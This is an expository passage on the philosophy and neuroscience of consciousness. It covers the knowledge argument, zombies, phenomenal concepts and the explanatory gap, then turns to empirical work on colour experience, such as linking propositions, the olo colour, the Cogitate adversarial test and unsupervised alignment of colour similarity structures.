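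Earl Conee gave a counterexample to the view that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to imagine it. Martha is very good at visualising shades that lie between shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she knows. She can now imagine cherry red, but Conee says she does not know what it looks like until she does so. Conversely, a person with no visual imagination who is staring at something green seems to know what green looks like, at least for the moment.

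Martine Nida-Rümelin's story of Marianna is harder for Lewis to answer. Marianna also grows up without seeing colour, but she moves to a house full of randomly coloured furniture and abstract paintings before she goes outdoors. When she is shown red, blue, green and yellow slides, she can wonder which matches the way the sky looks to other people. She may even guess the red one. By then she can recognise, remember and imagine all four colours, but she still has something to find out and can be wrong about it. Only information can be false, so at least part of what Mary learns on her release must be information.

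Conee suggested that Mary gains acquaintance rather than an ability or information, as when someone who has read a great deal about a city finally visits it. Brie Gertler objects that a physicalist needs to explain why having an experience is the most direct way to become acquainted with it. Mary can inspect a brain state with instruments, and if the experience is that brain state, it is unclear why inspection leaves her unacquainted with it. Marianna's case is also a problem for Conee's suggestion, because she is already acquainted with all four looks but doesn't know which one goes with the sky.

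### Jackson changes his mind

Jackson at first accepted that his argument led to epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences are effects of the brain but have no physical effects of their own. Awkwardly, this implies that when Mary sees the tomato and says "Wow!", the look of red does not cause her to say it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* dates his conversion to physicalism to the late 1990s. In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson says he has "capitulated" because the scientific case for physicalism is strong enough that the argument must go wrong somewhere.

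He does not accept the popular reply that physical facts guarantee the facts about experience even though nobody could deduce the facts about experience from the physical ones. He objects by comparison with gases, whose temperature we identify with the average kinetic energy of their molecules because that energy does what we take temperature to do. If our concept of temperature did not include what temperature does, he argues, we would have no more reason to say that gases have temperature than to say they have only molecular energy. He therefore thinks a physicalist must show how someone could, in principle, deduce the look of red from physics.

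His solution is representationalism, the view that an experience is a state that represents things as being a certain way. When someone sees a tomato, redness is a property that the experience represents the tomato as having, not a property of the experience itself. Someone who believes in fairies represents the world as containing something non-physical, but physicalists don't have to explain fairies in physical terms, because fairies don't exist. In the same way, if redness seems non-physical, physicalists can deny that anything has it.

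Jackson also explains why redness seems non-physical. Colour vision may have evolved to pick out food from its surroundings by optical patterns that are complicated and far from obvious. People take in this information at a glance, as though it were about a simple, intrinsic feature like roundness. No physical feature of a tomato is as simple as its redness appears to be, so people conclude that the redness must be non-physical.

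A belief can also represent a tomato as red, so he needs to say how an experience differs. He lists five features. An experience represents many things at once, inseparably (nobody sees a shape without seeing some colour, counting black, white and grey) and immediately. It also represents objects as acting on the perceiver, and it has a distinctive role in changing beliefs. He says that a state with these features has its phenomenology "for free". Mary comes to have states of this kind, and what she learns is how to recognise, remember and imagine them. He thus ends up agreeing with Lewis and Nemirow.

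*Does representationalism undermine the knowledge argument?* sums up Jackson's new position in two claims, that experiences are just representational states and that representation can be explained physically. The second claim could be true without the first. One can grant that physics explains how a state comes to have all five features and still ask why a state that has them is like anything for its subject. Jackson's account of the illusion is more persuasive, since it explains why redness would seem simple even if it were not. But it concerns the properties that tomatoes seem to have, and the original question was about what it is like for a person when tomatoes seem to have those properties.

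### Zombies

Cal, who has the same brain signals as Ann and Ben but no experience, is what philosophers call a zombie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* stresses that, unlike the zombies in films, these creatures are exactly like us in every physical respect and behave just as we do. Few people, if any, think that they exist. The argument needs only the following:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and nobody has any experience.
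2. If that is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.

The third premise follows from physicalism. If experience is nothing more than a physical process, duplicating the whole physical world would duplicate experience, just as copying every atom of a hurricane would copy the hurricane.

A situation can seem conceivable because people have failed to notice a contradiction in it, just as someone can miss a mistake in a long sum. Chalmers therefore asks what would remain conceivable after ideal reflection. A situation is conceivable in a weak sense if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone. It is conceivable in a stronger sense, which he regards as the central one, if someone could also imagine it clearly and coherently.

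Some physicalists, including Dennett, deny that zombies are conceivable. Others accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, so they reject the second premise, which infers possibility from conceivability. Their usual example is water. Nobody could discover by reasoning alone that water is H₂O, and before chemistry people could imagine it being something else, yet water could not have existed without H₂O.

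The analogy fails for much the same reason as Kripke's comparison with heat. People who think they are imagining water without H₂O are imagining a possible world in which some other clear, drinkable liquid fills the rivers, and wrongly describing that liquid as water. Their concept of water picks out the substance by how it looks and behaves, and another substance might have looked and behaved that way. If the concept of pain worked similarly, it would pick out a brain state by some further property, presumably how the state feels. The physicalist would then have to explain that property, and the original problem would return. Physicalists who use the analogy therefore need two concepts that pick out the same property without relying on any other property to do so.

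### A special kind of concept

Many physicalists think that phenomenal concepts, the concepts people have of their own experiences, work this way. They accept the epistemic gap and explain it by how these concepts function, an approach called the phenomenal concept strategy.

Levine had already traced the gap to how people identify the look of red, but had no full theory of the concepts involved. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, describes the usual contrast with water, though he doubts parts of it. Someone with a full physical description of the world could find water in it by searching for a tasteless, odourless liquid that flows in rivers. The concept of seeing red contains no such description, so nobody could find the experience in the physical description that way, even if it were there.

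Brian Loar, who gave the strategy its classic form in 1990, compared phenomenal concepts to the ability to recognise a kind of cactus. A walker in the desert may be able to think "one of those again" without knowing any botany, while a botanist has a different concept of the same plant. The walker recognises the cactus by its appearance, which is a different property from being that kind of cactus. Loar held that recognising an experience involves no such intermediate property, because the concept of seeing red refers to the same property that triggers it.

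Papineau once compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. A sentence can refer to a word by containing it in quotation marks. Similarly, he proposed, a thought can refer to an experience by having the form "that state: ...", where the experience itself, or a copy in imagination, fills the blank. Katalin Balog has developed a view of this kind. It would explain why Mary could not have such thoughts in her room, since she had nothing to fill the blank with. Papineau later gave up the comparison and argued that phenomenal concepts are a special case of the concepts people use in perception.

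On all these proposals, Mary after her release is like John in Amsterdam. She already knew that seeing a tomato puts people into a certain brain state, and she now knows the same fact under a concept she has just acquired.

Derek Ball and Michael Tye doubt that any concept of an experience requires having had that experience. People can think about many things they barely understand by relying on experts, and Mary can use the word "red" as others do before she has seen anything red. Torin Alter replies that she gains mastery of the concept when she sees red. This reply seems enough to defend the strategy, but it would equally defend the argument against physicalism, which also needs something that Mary cannot think, or cannot fully understand, in her room.

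### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no version of the strategy can work. Let C be the claim that people have concepts with whatever special features the strategy assigns to them, stated without assuming that anyone has experiences. Let E be our epistemic situation, including the fact that Mary gains real knowledge when she sees red. The physicalist needs P to explain C and C to explain E.

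Chalmers asks whether zombies would have the special concepts that are supposed to explain our epistemic situation. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves that lack these concepts, then the physical facts no more explain why we have the concepts than they explain why we have experiences, and there is still a gap, now between the physical facts and the concepts. If instead any physical duplicate must have the concepts, then zombies have them too. But zombies do not seem to be in our epistemic situation, so the concepts cannot explain it.

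To support this last claim, he imagines Zombie Mary leaving her own black-and-white room. She can now sort red things from green ones, and perhaps think "I am in this state now". But he sees no sign that she gains knowledge like Mary's, because she has no experience to know about. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether consciousness exists. The one who denies it seems to be right, although a person who denied it in our world would be wrong.

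The quotation model illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can embed one of its internal states, N, in a thought of the form "that state: N". If the engineer replaces N with a different state, M, that has the same causes and effects, nothing in the design suggests that the system would know the difference. It could know that it was in "this state", but not what the state was like. If we instead assume from the start that N is an experience, the model explains much better what Mary knows, but we have taken for granted what a physicalist has to explain.

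Physicalists have several answers. Balog suggests that a zombie's word "consciousness" refers to one of its brain states, so its statement "I am conscious" is true. She also imagines "Yogis", conscious people who can refer directly to brain states that have no feel. If the kind of concept that refers directly to experiences can also refer to states with no feel, its directness does not depend on anything non-physical. Chalmers replies that a Yogi learns only something trivial, such as "that sort of brain state is that sort of brain state", whereas Mary learns something substantial.

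That reply is plausible for Yogis, who can compare the states they merely detect with the ones they feel. It is less secure for zombies, because the judgment that a zombie knows less than Mary comes from the stipulation that it has no experiences. A physicalist who thinks zombies are impossible has some reason to distrust judgments about what they would know. But such physicalists usually accept that zombies are conceivable, and it is hard to accept this while denying that zombies would lack what Mary learns.

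Others think the strategy might explain something narrower, such as why people believe in a gap or why they cannot infer beliefs about experience from beliefs about the brain. A zombie could have the same beliefs and the same inability, so physics could presumably explain both. Chalmers objects that the arguments against physicalism start from Mary's knowledge, not merely her beliefs, so an account of the beliefs alone does not answer them. Block and Stalnaker instead question the link between conceivability and explanation. They deny that anyone could deduce the facts about water from physics by reasoning alone, and nobody thinks that water is therefore unexplained.

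The remaining option is to admit that physics does not explain the special concepts and to treat their identity with something in the brain as basic. Chalmers considers this the most reasonable response for a physicalist who accepts the gap. He grants that this admission does not refute physicalism, and says his dilemma was never meant to. But a physicalist who makes it can no longer claim that the strategy gives an independent reason to resist inferring an ontological gap from the epistemic one. Balog replied in 2012 that the dilemma gives no new reason to reject the strategy either, and that neither side can rationally compel the other to yield. That seems a fair description of this part of the debate. Even if the strategy succeeds, it explains why the gap remains without closing it.

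### Papineau and the intuition of dualism

Papineau now thinks that most physicalists misdescribe the gap when they say that mind-brain identities seem mysterious because nobody can deduce them from physics. Nobody can deduce "today is Tuesday" from physics either, and no one finds it mysterious. Identities also don't need explaining. After learning that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, someone might ask why he used two names, but it would make no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens.

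Papineau's own explanation is that people feel a gap because they do not really believe that experiences are brain processes. He notes that even professed materialists say brain processes "generate" or "give rise to" experience. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is something else, but H₂O does not give rise to water, because it is water. Similarly, someone who knows that Cicero was Tully is baffled by the suggestion that Cicero might have existed without Tully. If pain is a brain process, materialists should be just as baffled by the idea of a zombie, which has the brain process without the pain. Since they aren't, Papineau infers that at some level they still think of the two as distinct.

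Papineau considers several reasons why this intuition might persist. One is culture, since Christian theology and older science both took dualism for granted. Another comes from the psychologist Paul Bloom, who holds that infants have separate mental systems for reasoning about minds and about objects. Papineau objects that Bloom's account would also predict dualist intuitions about mental states that don't feel like anything, such as someone's unexpressed belief that Jack stole the tarts, and people don't have those intuitions.

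Papineau has long favoured an explanation he calls the antipathetic fallacy. When people consider whether seeing red is a certain activity in the visual area V4, the words "seeing red" often bring a faint image of red to mind, while the words about V4 do not. The description of the brain activity then seems to leave out the experience. But a phrase can refer to an experience without producing one. Pär Sundström has pointed out that, on this explanation, people should also resist the statement "seeing red is John's most salient current experience", but they don't seem to. Papineau suggests that people may secretly imagine red for both halves of that statement, and he would like to see experiments on the question.

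He denies that the intuition is evidence for dualism. Most dualists accept that every physical effect has a physical cause, and he argues that this commits them to epiphenomenalism. If so, non-physical experiences have no influence on what people say or believe, and people would be just as inclined towards dualism if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, an observation that is equally probable on two hypotheses favours neither. This is a good argument against epiphenomenalists who cite the popularity of their view, but not against dualists who think that experiences affect the brain.

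Papineau's claim that nothing would remain unexplained is less convincing. He is right that identities need no explanation, but we need a reason to believe them. His reason is that the experience and the brain process occur together and have the same causes and effects. A property dualist who believes in psychophysical laws also expects them to occur together. The case for identity therefore rests mainly on the claim that physical effects have only physical causes. That claim gives us a reason to think that pain is some physical process, but it does not make it any clearer why that process hurts.

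### McGinn and the limits of human concepts

Colin McGinn agrees with physicalists that experience involves nothing supernatural, and with their opponents that nothing we know explains it. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argued that some natural property of the brain explains experience, but that human beings cannot form the concept of that property, a limit he called "cognitive closure". A monkey cannot grasp the concept of an electron, and there is no reason to expect human minds to be free of such limits.

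McGinn argued that we have two sources of concepts here, introspection and perception, and that neither can give us a concept of the property that explains how experiences depend on the brain. We can introspect our experiences but not their dependence on the brain. When we perceive the brain, even with the best instruments, we observe things arranged in space, and no experience is among them. Scientists do infer things that they cannot perceive, but McGinn held that they do so only to explain what they do perceive. Since we can explain everything observable about the brain in physical terms, no inference from those observations would lead to the property we need.

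If McGinn is right, experience has a natural explanation that no human being could understand, so the gap reflects our own limits and doesn't show that physicalism is false. The weak point in his argument is his account of how scientists form concepts. Physicists have developed concepts, such as curved spacetime, that resemble nothing in perception, and researchers who study experience can likewise look beyond observations of the brain for concepts that would explain people's reports and brain activity together. His comparison with monkeys is also imperfect, because people understand the question about experience, while a monkey doesn't understand the question about electrons. Understanding the question doesn't guarantee that people can understand the answer, but it makes their failure to find one so far weak evidence that they never will.

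### What philosophers and other people think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of philosophers from around the world. Of the 7,685 invited, 1,785 completed it. The percentages below combine respondents who accepted each answer with those who leaned towards it.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 15.9% |
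| Zombies | Inconceivable 16.4%, conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, other 22.5% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 7.9% |

Physicalism and the belief in a hard problem are each more popular than the alternative. Their percentages add up to more than 100, so at least one philosopher in seven accepts both, unless different kinds of people answered the two questions. The most common view of zombies is that they are conceivable but not possible, and defending it requires something like the phenomenal concept strategy.

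Only about 1,000 people answered the question about the hard problem. The survey assigned it to a sixth of the participants, and the other respondents chose to answer it, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. In *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers, Bourget and Chalmers, also acknowledge the common complaint that the answers on offer often overlapped or left out other views. They do not treat the results as evidence of who is right, because it is unclear whether philosophers' opinions tend towards the truth. The figures do show that some philosophers who are not dualists accept the gap.

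Most people outside philosophy share Jackson's original intuition about Mary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner in which 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. The result was similar across demographic groups. The survey supports the claim that she gains something, which Lewis, Loar and most other physicalists accept, but it does not show whether she gains a new fact.

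Intuitions about zombies may be less robust. Fischer and Sytsma, in *Zombie Intuitions*, suspected that the word "zombie" influences people. Over 80 per cent of a random sample of its uses in American English had the Hollywood sense, and the typical film zombie has no inner life. They asked people to imagine that scientists copy a person molecule by molecule, so that the copy has the same brain and behaves in the same way, but "all is dark inside". Some participants read about a "zombie" and others about a "duplicate", and both groups rated on a seven-point scale whether it would have conscious experiences, feelings and sensations.

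Of 638 eligible participants, 247 passed the checks on attention and comprehension. Those who read about a "duplicate" tended to agree that it would be conscious, while those who read the same description with the word "zombie" were neutral on average. The difference was half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word "zombie" supports the intuition that the zombie argument relies on.

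The experiment gives a reason to avoid the word, but it provides less evidence about the argument. Chalmers himself believes that a physical duplicate of a person would be conscious, given the actual laws of nature. Someone who expects the duplicate to be conscious may therefore still find an unconscious one conceivable. Asking people directly about conceivability does not work well either. In a preliminary study, participants who found the scenario more contradictory were not significantly less likely to call it conceivable, which suggests that they were not using the words as philosophers do. Some participants may also not have taken the metaphor "all is dark inside" to mean a complete lack of experience.

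A framing effect can weaken the zombie argument to the extent that people accept its first premise because of how a story is worded. But Chalmers also bases the premise on the claim that physical descriptions yield only structure and function, which a survey can't test.

### Why people report a gap

Whoever is right, people say that experience is hard to explain. In 2018, Chalmers called the problem of explaining why they think so the "meta-problem". It is one of the easy problems in his sense.

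*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) discusses an answer that Andy Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019. Clark's team treats the brain as a system that constantly infers the causes of its sensory input. It infers some things, such as the redness of a predator's beak, with very high confidence, because an animal that hesitated would be in danger. People can stay certain of that redness while changing their minds about everything else, including whether they are dreaming. They therefore come to think of it as a special kind of thing, more certain than the world that causes it.

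Fernando and colleagues think this omits a social cause. Humans, unlike other apes, have a strong desire to make their inner states understood, and they invent words and pictures to do it. But the eye sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second, while a person reading takes in about 190 bits per second. Because a description can convey only a small fraction of what someone sees, every explanation of an experience seems to leave something out.

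This may well explain why people find it frustrating to describe a landscape, but it fits the look of red less well. A plain red wall contains very little detail, and a few numbers could describe its shade, yet its look seems as hard to explain as a landscape's. Conversely, nobody could describe the position of every leaf in a forest, but nobody concludes from this that forests are non-physical. Clark's proposal fits better because it concerns simple qualities, but many confident perceptual judgments, such as that a table is square, produce no comparable puzzle.

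Illusionists hold that experience does not have the special properties it seems to have. They expect a good answer to the meta-problem of why people believe in the gap to remove the hard problem too. But identifying what causes the belief would not be enough. Psychologists could presumably explain why people believe that seven is a prime number without making that belief doubtful. To discredit the belief in a gap, the explanation would also have to show that people would hold it whether or not it was true.

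## What brain measurements explain about experience

A brain scan can show that an area becomes more active when someone looks at a tomato, but it does not show how the tomato looks to that person. To draw a conclusion about experience from neural data, a researcher therefore needs a premise that connects the two. Experimenters often leave this premise unstated, even though it limits what they can conclude about experience from a result.

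### Linking propositions

In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley argued that words for sensations and words for physiology belong to different realms of discourse, so an argument that uses both needs an explicit statement connecting them, which he called a linking hypothesis. He found only one general linking hypothesis that he considered rigorous enough, which was that if two stimuli cause physically indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain, the subject must report indistinguishable sensations. For instance, two lights that excite all three cone types equally must look the same.

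*Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) traces the idea to T. H. Huxley, who suggested in 1881 that thought may be a function of the brain in the mathematical sense, so that each brain state goes with only one experience. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can establish that two whole brain states are identical. Brindley's version is easier to use because it concerns only the signals that leave the sense organs.

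The vision scientist Davida Teller was less strict than Brindley. In *Linking Propositions* (1984), which Noe and Thompson (2002) chose for their collection *Vision and Mind*, she sorted the premises that her colleagues actually used into families. The most secure family concerns identity:

| Proposition | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | two neural states are identical | the experiences are identical |
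| Contrapositive of Identity | two experiences differ | the neural states differ |
| Converse of Identity | two experiences are identical | the neural states are identical |
| Contrapositive of the converse | two neural states differ | the experiences differ |

Identity and its contrapositive are logically equivalent, and Teller thought most visual scientists would accept them as axioms. The converse does not follow from them, and it is false for the eye. Two lights can excite the cones differently and still look the same, because later stages of the visual system discard the difference. The converse is more plausible for what Teller and her colleague Edward Pugh called the "bridge locus", the neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of visual perception. But Teller suspected that even these neurons have more distinct states than there are experiences.

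These propositions concern only sameness and difference, so they don't specify which experience goes with which state. If we apply them within one person, all four hold equally for Ann, to whom a tomato looks red, and for Ben, to whom it looks green.

Brindley also divided experiments into two classes. Class A observations show whether a subject can tell two stimuli apart. Class B observations cover everything else, including what colour something looks and how bright it seems. Morgan and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb that a task is Class A if one could train a pigeon to do it by rewarding correct answers. A pigeon can learn to peck at the longer of two lines. But this training would not show that the bird is subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, because it might just have learned to peck at the figure with the larger outline.

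Morgan and colleagues think no clear linking hypothesis supports Class B observations. In one of their experiments, people judged whether the middle of three blobs lay above or below a line through the other two. When people followed a rule of answering "up" whenever they were unsure, their answers shifted just as if the blob had begun to look higher, and their precision stayed the same. An experimenter cannot tell from such data alone whether the blob's appearance or the person's guessing has changed. Better designs can make a guessing rule an unlikely explanation, and researchers need them because phenomenal character is studied mostly through Class B observations.

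### A new signal and a new colour

The study of "olo", the colour people see when a laser targets only their M cones, used both classes of observation. Five subjects made 222 colour matches. They looked slightly to one side of a square less than one degree wide, in which the laser's colour alternated with one they could adjust. After the subjects diluted olo with white, it matched single wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres.

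The contrapositive of Identity implies that if olo looks different from every ordinary light, the eye must send the brain a different signal for it. That is a safe inference, but Fong and colleagues already knew that the signal was different. They predicted that a signal that never occurs in natural vision would produce a colour never seen in natural vision. This relies on the riskier premise that different neural states go with different experiences. The prediction's success is informative because later stages of the visual system could have discarded the difference, in which case olo would have matched an ordinary blue-green.

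Fong and colleagues also gave the subjects tasks with correct answers. The subjects had to say which of four ways a red line pointed on an olo background, or which way a red dot was rotating. The team made the red and olo equally bright, so only hue could reveal the line or the dot. The subjects did both tasks reliably, but when the pulses landed two cones off target, the subjects could only guess. An animal without language could in principle do these tasks, so the result does not depend on anyone's description of a colour.

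Separately, subjects described olo as "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They consistently rated its saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength lights of similar hue. These answers are evidence of how olo looks only if people's words and ratings follow their experience. That assumption is reasonable here because the color matches agree with the answers, and guessing could hardly explain both.

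People who have never seen olo are a little like Mary before her release, but anyone who knows what blue-green looks like can try to imagine a more saturated version, much as Conee's Martha could imagine cherry red. The names the subjects chose for olo suggest that the imagined colour would be roughly right. But this way of predicting what olo looks like starts from colours that people have already seen, and the cone signals only indicate how far to go beyond them.

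### Keeping the stimulus constant

The cones are not the neural correlate of a colour experience. As Teller and Pugh argued, stimulating the right neurons deeper in the brain would presumably produce the same experience without a retina. To find those neurons, researchers often keep the stimulus constant while the experience changes.

When one eye sees a face and the other a house, people usually see the two images alternate rather than blend. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) describes how researchers trained monkeys to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. When the researchers showed a face to one eye and a house to the other, the monkeys alternately held and released the button. Similar neural activity accompanied the alternation in monkeys and in people.

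Kim and colleagues adapted the method to colour, in a study whose abstract Neuroscience News reproduces. They varied the colour people saw over time without changing the stimulation of the retina. Brain scans showed that activity in the later visual areas V4 and VO1 corresponded to the colour people saw, whereas activity in V1 and V2 corresponded to the light. This agrees with the monkey study that found no effect of remembered colour in V1, and it is evidence against the idea that colour appearance begins there.

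These experiments are based on the premise that if brain activity changes when the reported experience changes, while the stimulus stays the same, the activity is connected with the experience. But when what a person sees switches from a face to a house, the person also notices the switch, pays attention to something new and prepares to report it. The activity might be related to any of these.

### The Cogitate test

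The Cogitate Consortium tried to avoid this problem by showing people clearly visible images, most of which required no response. It tested two theories whose supporters had agreed in advance which results would count against them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

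Global neuronal workspace theory develops Baars's idea of a broadcast within the brain. It gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where a burst of activity called "ignition" is supposed to start the broadcast. Integrated information theory identifies experience with a certain kind of causal structure and locates the physical basis of experience mainly towards the back of the cortex. The consortium could not easily test the mathematical core of either theory, so it tested their predictions about where and when brain activity should occur.

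Researchers with no stake in either theory collected data from 256 people. They scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw images of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes. Each image faced left, right or forwards and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to respond only to rare targets, such as one particular face. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious even of the images irrelevant to their task.

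One part of the test relied on the contrapositive of Identity. A face turned to the left looks different from one turned to the right, so if prefrontal activity supplies the content of visual experience, it must differ between the two. The researchers could decode whether a patient was seeing a face or an object with over 95 per cent accuracy from electrodes at the back of the cortex, and with about 70 per cent accuracy from prefrontal electrodes. They could decode which way a face was turned with about 95 per cent accuracy from the back of the cortex, where guessing would give 33 per cent, but could not decode it at all from the prefrontal electrodes. The magnetic recordings gave 35 per cent accuracy for prefrontal areas, and even that may reflect signals leaking from other areas.

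This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex does not broadcast everything people see. It isn't conclusive, because the premise requires only that some difference exist, and that difference might be too fine for these instruments to detect. The consortium acknowledges that it had no recordings from single neurons.

The two theories also disagree about how long neural activity must last to sustain an experience. According to integrated information theory, an experience that lasts 1.5 seconds needs 1.5 seconds of activity. According to the workspace theory, a continuous experience needs only one ignition when the image appears and another when it disappears, and the brain stores the content without sustained activity in between. The experimenters therefore looked for each theory's pattern in the region where that theory predicts it.

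The workspace theory predicted one burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pair, though many responded when the image appeared. The same analysis found the pair at ten electrodes in the visual cortex, so the method could detect it. People's experience changed when the image vanished, and the theory did not explain that change.

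The results on duration fit integrated information theory better, but only partly. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the image was on the screen. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face presumably still looked turned that way. The theory also predicts sustained high-frequency synchrony between early and later visual areas. The planned analysis found only brief synchrony at low frequencies. The patients had just 12 electrodes in V1 and V2, which could have missed a sustained signal there, but the magnetic recordings did not show one either.

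The consortium says it set out to challenge the theories, not to discover neural correlates. The distinction matters because failures are more informative than successes. If a region's activity doesn't differ when an experience does, that activity cannot be the whole basis of the experience, whereas a region whose activity does differ may be only an early stage of processing. The retina, for example, registers which way a face is turned for as long as the face is on the screen, but nobody thinks experience happens there.

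### Reading a colour from other people's brains

Before 2025, researchers could use a brain scan to decode which colour someone was looking at, but only after recording that person's responses to colours. Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, decoded the colour using other people's responses instead. They scanned 15 people with normal colour vision who were looking at expanding red, green or yellow rings at two brightness levels.

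Brains differ in shape, so the researchers first had to work out which parts of one brain correspond to which parts of another. They did this using only black-and-white checkerboard patterns, which they moved across the visual field to map which part of the cortex responds to each location. Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* describes how they then trained a computer model on the colour responses of everyone except one person and used it to predict which colour that person was seeing. The predictions were significantly better than chance.

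The method works because each visual area has its own map of colour preferences, and the maps are similar in different people. In one area, for example, the cortex that processes the centre of the visual field responds more to yellow, and the cortex that processes the edges of the field responds more to red. According to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025), Bannert and Bartels suspect that some functional or evolutionary pressure keeps the maps alike.

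Concluding that red looks the same to different people requires the premise that people whose brains respond alike have similar experiences. Brindley's hypothesis doesn't provide this premise, because it compares two stimuli for one subject. Bannert says in an interview for *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025) that the mapping from neural processes to experience "may still differ wildly across people". Most physicalists would deny this, and so would a property dualist who believes that the same psychophysical laws apply to everyone. They may be right, but the experiment does not test the premise.

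There is also reason to doubt that the shared pattern is what makes yellow look yellow. A lemon still looks yellow when one looks slightly to the side of it, although it then stimulates a part of the map with different preferences. The map lets a computer identify the colour, but the experience may depend on something finer that an fMRI scan can't resolve. The experiment also included only three colours, not including blue.

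### Matching colours without labels

Researchers can also compare people's colour experiences by how similar different colours look to them. The usual method is to correlate two people's similarity ratings for the same pairs of colours. But an early version of *Is my "red" your "red"?* points out that this method assumes from the start that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to the other's, and so rules out the possibility that my "red" is your "blue".

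Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoid the assumption by removing the labels. Suppose the members of one group rate how different colours look on a scale from 0 to 10. They put red and orange 3 apart, red and blue 8 apart, and orange and blue 9 apart. A second group rates the same patches, but the computer knows these only as X, Y and Z. X and Y are 3 apart, X and Z are 8 apart, and Y and Z are 9 apart. The computer tries different ways of pairing the two sets and chooses the one that minimises

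Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ₚ₍ⱼ₎)²

where Dᵢⱼ is the first group's difference between colours i and j, p(i) is the second group's colour that the pairing assigns to i, and D′ is the second group's difference. The sum covers every pair of colours. If X is red, Y orange and Z blue, the total is 0. Exchanging X and Y raises it to 2, and exchanging X and Z raises it to 72. The computer thus recovers the labels from the differences alone. The full method, called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, also lets one colour correspond partly to several others.

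The researchers used 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs, and compared groups of people rather than individuals. The similarity structures of different groups with typical colour vision could be aligned correctly, so that red matched red and blue matched blue, but they could not be aligned with those of colour-blind people. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), an earlier study with the same method, shows how demanding the test is. The ratings of people with atypical colour vision correlated at 0.57 with typical ratings, but the computer matched only seven of the 93 colours correctly (7.5 per cent).

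This work uses people's ratings of colour similarity and does not measure the brain. Its premise is that colours that people rate as similar also look similar to them, which makes it Class B evidence. To conclude that two people have the same experience of red, one must also assume that experiences with the same place in the same structure are the same.

### Why a simple exchange of red and green would not fit

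The alignment works only if each colour has a distinctive place in the structure. In the toy model of Ann and Ben, red and green are equally far from grey, so exchanging them changes none of the differences between colours. An exchange f preserves the structure of a colour space if d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of colours x and y, where d(x, y) is how different x and y look.

Real colour space is less symmetrical. Yellow turns brown when it is dark enough, but dark blue still looks blue. Yellow also takes up a narrower band of the spectrum than green. Swapping yellow and blue would disturb these relations. Swapping red and green while keeping yellow and blue fixed would also change the relations between colours if, for instance, the most saturated red differs more from grey than the most saturated green does.

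Suppose that in the toy model red is 0.5 from grey and green only 0.3. Ann says that the tomato differs more from the grey card than the lettuce does, which correctly describes how they look to her. Ben says the same because he has the same brain signals. But to him the tomato looks green and the lettuce red, so the lettuce looks more different from grey. He is therefore wrong about his own experience, and nothing could make him notice. He made no such mistake in the symmetrical version. The asymmetry therefore rules Ben out for anyone who assumes that people's judgments of similarity are generally right, though he remains conceivable.

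Some inversions might be discovered. Dee, for example, is an imaginary person whose L and M cones have exchanged pigments, so that a tomato gives her brain the signal that a lettuce gives Ann's. If that signal looks green to both women, the tomato has the same place in Dee's similarity structure as the lettuce has in Ann's. With enough colours and an asymmetrical space, the alignment method could detect this. It could not detect Ben's inversion, because he gives exactly the same ratings as Ann.

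Neuroscientists have found asymmetries in the cortex too. *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color* reports stronger spiking in primate V1 for red than for green (0.44 against 0.18 on its scale) and for blue than for yellow (0.30 against 0.20). More activity does not always make a colour look more vivid, since black drew the strongest response (0.53) but does not look more vivid than red. Researchers can infer little about how a colour looks from the strength of a single response, so they need to compare the whole pattern of relations.

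### The structural programme

Researchers in the structural programme try to match the relations among experiences to the relations among neural states. In 1896, before neuroscientists could test the idea, the psychologist G. E. Müller proposed as an axiom that the more similar two sensations are, the more similar the brain processes that go with them. He added that a sensation that can vary in a certain number of directions must depend on a process that can vary in as many.

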